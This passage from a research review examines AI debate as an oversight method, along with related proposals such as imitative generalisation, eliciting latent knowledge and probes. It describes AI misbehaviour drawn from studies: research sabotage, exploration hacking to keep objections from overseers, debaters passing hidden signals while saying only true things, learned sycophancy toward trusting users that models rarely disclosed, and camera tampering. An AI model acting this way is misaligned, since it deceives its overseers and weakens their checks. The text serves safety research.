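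Christiano doubts that people could wait without falling behind. He compares relying on accessible information to running a company entirely on metrics that are easy to test. The company would let its code become unmaintainable and use up its customers' goodwill, because the metrics don't capture either. If inaccessible information is as valuable as he expects, AI systems that act on it could outcompete people who rely only on what they can check. Irving and colleagues' argument for waiting therefore holds only if other developers wait too, or if the knowledge people give up isn't worth much.

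### A safety case built on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Marie Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on a system trained this way. It considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and does work that would take people one to two weeks. It then sends back a paper, and the company resets the data centre. A checking version of the model debates the paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it is judged true in every debate.

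The case makes four main claims.

1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. Near any such equilibrium, the system answers at most a small fraction of questions wrongly.
3. Continued training during deployment stops the error rate from rising much.
4. At that error rate, the system can't cause an unacceptable outcome in the setting where the company uses it.

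Claim 2 is the step from winning debates to honesty. Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, which is closer to what Evans and colleagues call truthfulness. None of the four claims is about what the agent believes.

Nobody can check all the agent's answers directly, so the developer argues for claim 2 by comparing them with the results of an imaginary procedure. The procedure writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge rule on each line of debate. The developer must show that debate gives almost the same answers as this procedure, which requires debate rules that defeat obfuscated arguments. The developer must also show that those answers are mostly true. For that, human judges must not make large systematic errors, the simulation must match them, and the answers must be stable enough that small differences from the procedure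 don't matter. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to support the stability assumption, so they leave its evidence box blank.

#### What the case assumes about training and deployment

Claim 1 could fail because of exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. For instance, a debater might never raise a good objection, to keep people from hearing it. One possible check is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence against exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues have several ideas of this kind but know of no robust method.

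Training might also settle at a poor local equilibrium or take too long to find a good one. One possible cause of delay is that knowledge learned from examples is hard to turn into step-by-step arguments.

Claim 4 requires a setting where a few bad actions can't do great harm. If the agent takes 10,000 actions in one session and one in 1,000 is bad, the company should expect about ten bad actions. The safety case pessimistically assumes that the agent coordinates them to do as much damage as possible. The company is probably safe if sabotage would take 100 bad actions, but the argument fails if it would take five.

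Under Claim 3, the company doesn't need an agent that is honest by disposition. During deployment, the company keeps submitting the agent's answers and actions to debate and regularly retrains the agent on the results. An agent that cares only about winning would keep giving correct answers as long as they win. But if one bad action could be catastrophic, retraining would come too late, and the company would need to know how the agent behaves when it doesn't expect a debate to catch it. Buhl and colleagues accept that their case doesn't cover such settings, which probably include those involving the most dangerous superhuman systems.

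#### When a true answer has no winning argument

In this safety case, a true answer that can't win mainly makes the system less useful. Under prover-estimator debate, the protocol Buhl and colleagues have in mind, a question whose arguments are too unstable gets no answer, which isn't an error. Similarly, if a debater knows something only from seeing many examples, debate may cover fewer questions. Buhl and colleagues worry more about false answers that can win, for instance through shifts of meaning. Cross-examination is meant to catch these shifts, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it.

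The company still has to decide what happens when a debate gives no answer. One question for debate is whether a proposed action is the right next step in the research. If the agent goes ahead without an answer, the company can't use the limit on wrong answers to judge whether that action was safe. The company would need to treat a missing answer as a refusal. To be useful, the agent would need missing answers to be rare enough that it could still get its work done.

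Buhl and colleagues don't think current techniques are enough to turn their sketch into a strong safety argument. They also leave open how far honest answers would lead to safe actions, even if the four claims held.

### Honest debates with a hidden aim

A debater can pursue an aim of its own without saying anything false. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) imagine a debate over whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater correctly shows that it is, but chooses evidence suggesting that poor maintenance caused the damage. The judge reaches the right verdict and also forms an impression of the cause, which wasn't part of the question. An opponent rewarded only for the verdict has little reason to dispute that impression.

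A simple search problem shows how a correct answer can carry an extra message. A debater has to find any one marked entry in a list. If three quarters of the marked entries are in the second half of the list, a random search will return one from that half 75% of the time. The answer is therefore a hint about where the marks are. The debater could strengthen or distort the hint by searching one half more often, and every answer it gave would still be correct.

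Holland and colleagues measure this freedom in the version of the doubly-efficient protocol for judgements on which people differ. Alice states a probability for each step of a long computation, and Bob can challenge any probability that is too far off. Alice also knows a hidden fact with two possible values. She raises all her probabilities by a small amount Δ if it has one value and lowers them by Δ if it has the other.

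Let d set the accuracy required at each step, with a larger d requiring more. If Δ is below 1/(16d), Alice's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the chance that the full computation would come out in her favour. The transcript also reveals information about the hidden fact, and the amount grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where T is the number of steps, until little is left to reveal.

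This particular signal seems faint given the numbers in the protocol. Since d is at least 150, that guarantee covers shifts of at most 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points. At that size, Δ²T reaches 1 only after 2,400² steps, or about 5.8 million, though this is a rough scale because the theorem leaves out constant factors. A debater arguing in ordinary language has much more freedom to choose its evidence, wording and emphasis, but the theorems don't measure the effect of that freedom.

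The theorems also don't distinguish helpful hints from manipulation. If poor maintenance did damage the bridge, the judge might be glad to know. Holland and colleagues mention another possible measure, how close the debater brings the judge's beliefs to a chosen target. That would be nearer to a measure of manipulation, but their results are about how much information the transcript reveals.

As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge Alice's average error over the last W steps, because random errors tend to cancel out in an average and a constant shift does not. The new rule reliably catches shifts of 1/(d√W) or more, so W has to exceed 256 for the rule to catch shifts that were safe for Alice under the old one. When the true answer is in her favour, Alice still wins at least 60% of the time if she adds no shift, but less than 1% of the time if she adds a shift large enough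 to catch. A larger W means more work for the judge. Alice could also try alternating upward and downward shifts in a pattern that depends on the hidden fact, since these would cancel out in the average. Holland and colleagues claim protection only against the strategy they studied.

Buhl and colleagues anticipated part of this problem in their 2025 safety case, noting that their checks might pass a paper whose claims are all true but subtly misleading. Debating the agent's individual actions as well as the finished paper should reduce the risk, but they think other methods might be needed.

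### Reaching knowledge that has no argument

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points out that most methods for helping people oversee AI rely on the AI's own explanations. These explanations may leave out knowledge that a model has learned from data but that is hard to put into words. Researchers have proposed ways to access this knowledge without requiring a debater to win an argument for it.

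#### Imitative generalisation

Suppose a debater says that energy arguments usually work better than force arguments on a certain kind of physics problem. Its only evidence may be that they did in the problems it learned from. Barnes told Filan that repeatedly splitting the examples in every such debate would be impractical. Imitative generalisation, which Christiano first described as "learning the prior", instead goes through the data once and stores the lessons in a form people can use.

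Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, explains the method with an example in which people have to label photographs of dogs whose breeds they don't know. Every husky in the labelled photographs happens to be on snow. A neural network trained on these photographs might learn that a husky is an image with many white pixels, and then mislabel a husky on grass. The method instead looks for good written instructions for labelling the breeds.

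1. Take a candidate set of instructions, z, for recognising each breed.
2. Ask people how plausible z is, given what they know about dogs in general.
3. Have people use z on the labelled photographs, and note the probability they give to each correct label.
4. Search for the z with the highest total score, log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z). Here P(z) is the plausibility from step 2, and the sum adds up the log-probabilities of the correct labels yᵢ for photographs xᵢ.
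5. Have people use the best z on the new photographs, and train a model to imitate their labels.

Models that imitate people's judgements can do most of steps 2 and 3. Suppose people find "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" 1,000 times as plausible as "a husky is any dog on snow". The first rule then starts with a lead of about 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000, and is chosen if both rules fit the labelled photographs equally well. In ordinary training, the choice would depend on the network's inductive biases.

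With such a z, a debate could end either at a step that the judge can check or by appealing to what people have learned from the data. The debater with the physics rule could point to the part of z that supports it, and the opponent could dispute only what z contains. This could make an answer that rests on experience defensible.

Barnes calls the method a research proposal because it has many open questions. The hardest is how to represent z. Text that recorded everything a vision network has learned would be extremely long, and nobody knows how to explain in words what a network has learned about protein folding. A neural network with notes on what each part detects would be more compact, but people would still have to check that the notes were right. Another candidate for z is "copy the output of this neural network", which could fit the labels perfectly but would leave people trusting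 a system they don't understand. People would have to find that instruction so implausible that a more informative z could beat it. *Notes on Learning the Prior* also describes the original idea as very high-level, with details still to work out.

*Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (Biddulph et al., 2026) tested a related idea on a small scale. It improved a model's reward by rewriting the model's instructions and leaving its weights alone, so new strategies generally had to appear in the text. In one of the three settings, the reward favoured agreeing with users' false beliefs if the users were trusting, but not if they were sceptical. The resulting instructions told the model to look for signs of trust, confirm the beliefs of trusting users and debunk those of the others. These instructions amounted to a readable version of Christiano's instrumental policy. Models trained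 for the same reward in the usual way very rarely mentioned in their reasoning that they treated the two groups differently.

Deleting the offending instructions generally reduced the bad behaviour and kept useful advice. But in two of the three settings, no written instructions led to as much reward as ordinary training, perhaps because some strategies are hard to put into words. One reader noticed the similarity to imitative generalisation but knew of no experiments on that method itself.

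#### Reading beliefs from a model's internals

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts what cameras will show after a series of actions. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that people look happy on screen whatever is really happening. The model has to take the tampering into account to predict the pictures, so in some sense it has information about it. The problem is how to get the model to report the tampering.

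One approach uses a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. Researchers give the model statements that they know to be true or false, train the probe to tell the true ones from the false ones, and then use it on statements they can't check. In a debate, a good probe might reveal that a debater believes one answer while arguing for another, even if no opponent could win by pointing this out.

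However, a probe can go wrong for the same reason as a debater. Among the labelled statements, the true ones are also the ones the researchers consider true. A probe could learn to detect either property, and the two might differ on exactly the questions nobody can check. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, published in April 2025, notes that better human feedback may therefore not be enough. Training may also need regularisation, an added preference for some kinds of solution over others.

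Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, has suggested using models as microscopes. People would examine what a model had learned and apply that knowledge themselves instead of using the model directly. Barnes reports that a team at OpenAI learned a lot about identifying dog breeds from pictures showing what different parts of vision networks respond to. She thought it was too early to say whether such tools could reveal everything a network has learned.

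Even partial tools could add evidence to a safety case. Buhl and colleagues suggest combining debate with separate arguments based on a model's internals or its observed behaviour, so that the case doesn't depend on any one method being flawless.

If developers used a probe to reward honesty, though, training could change what the probe measures. Evans and colleagues warn that a system with something to gain from lying might become harder to interpret. It might also come to believe the falsehoods that training rewards, which they call strategic delusion. Suppose a debater is rewarded for winning and penalized for any statement it doesn't believe. On a question where only a false answer can win, it would do best by believing that answer. The probe would then correctly classify the debater as honest, but the user would still get a false answer.
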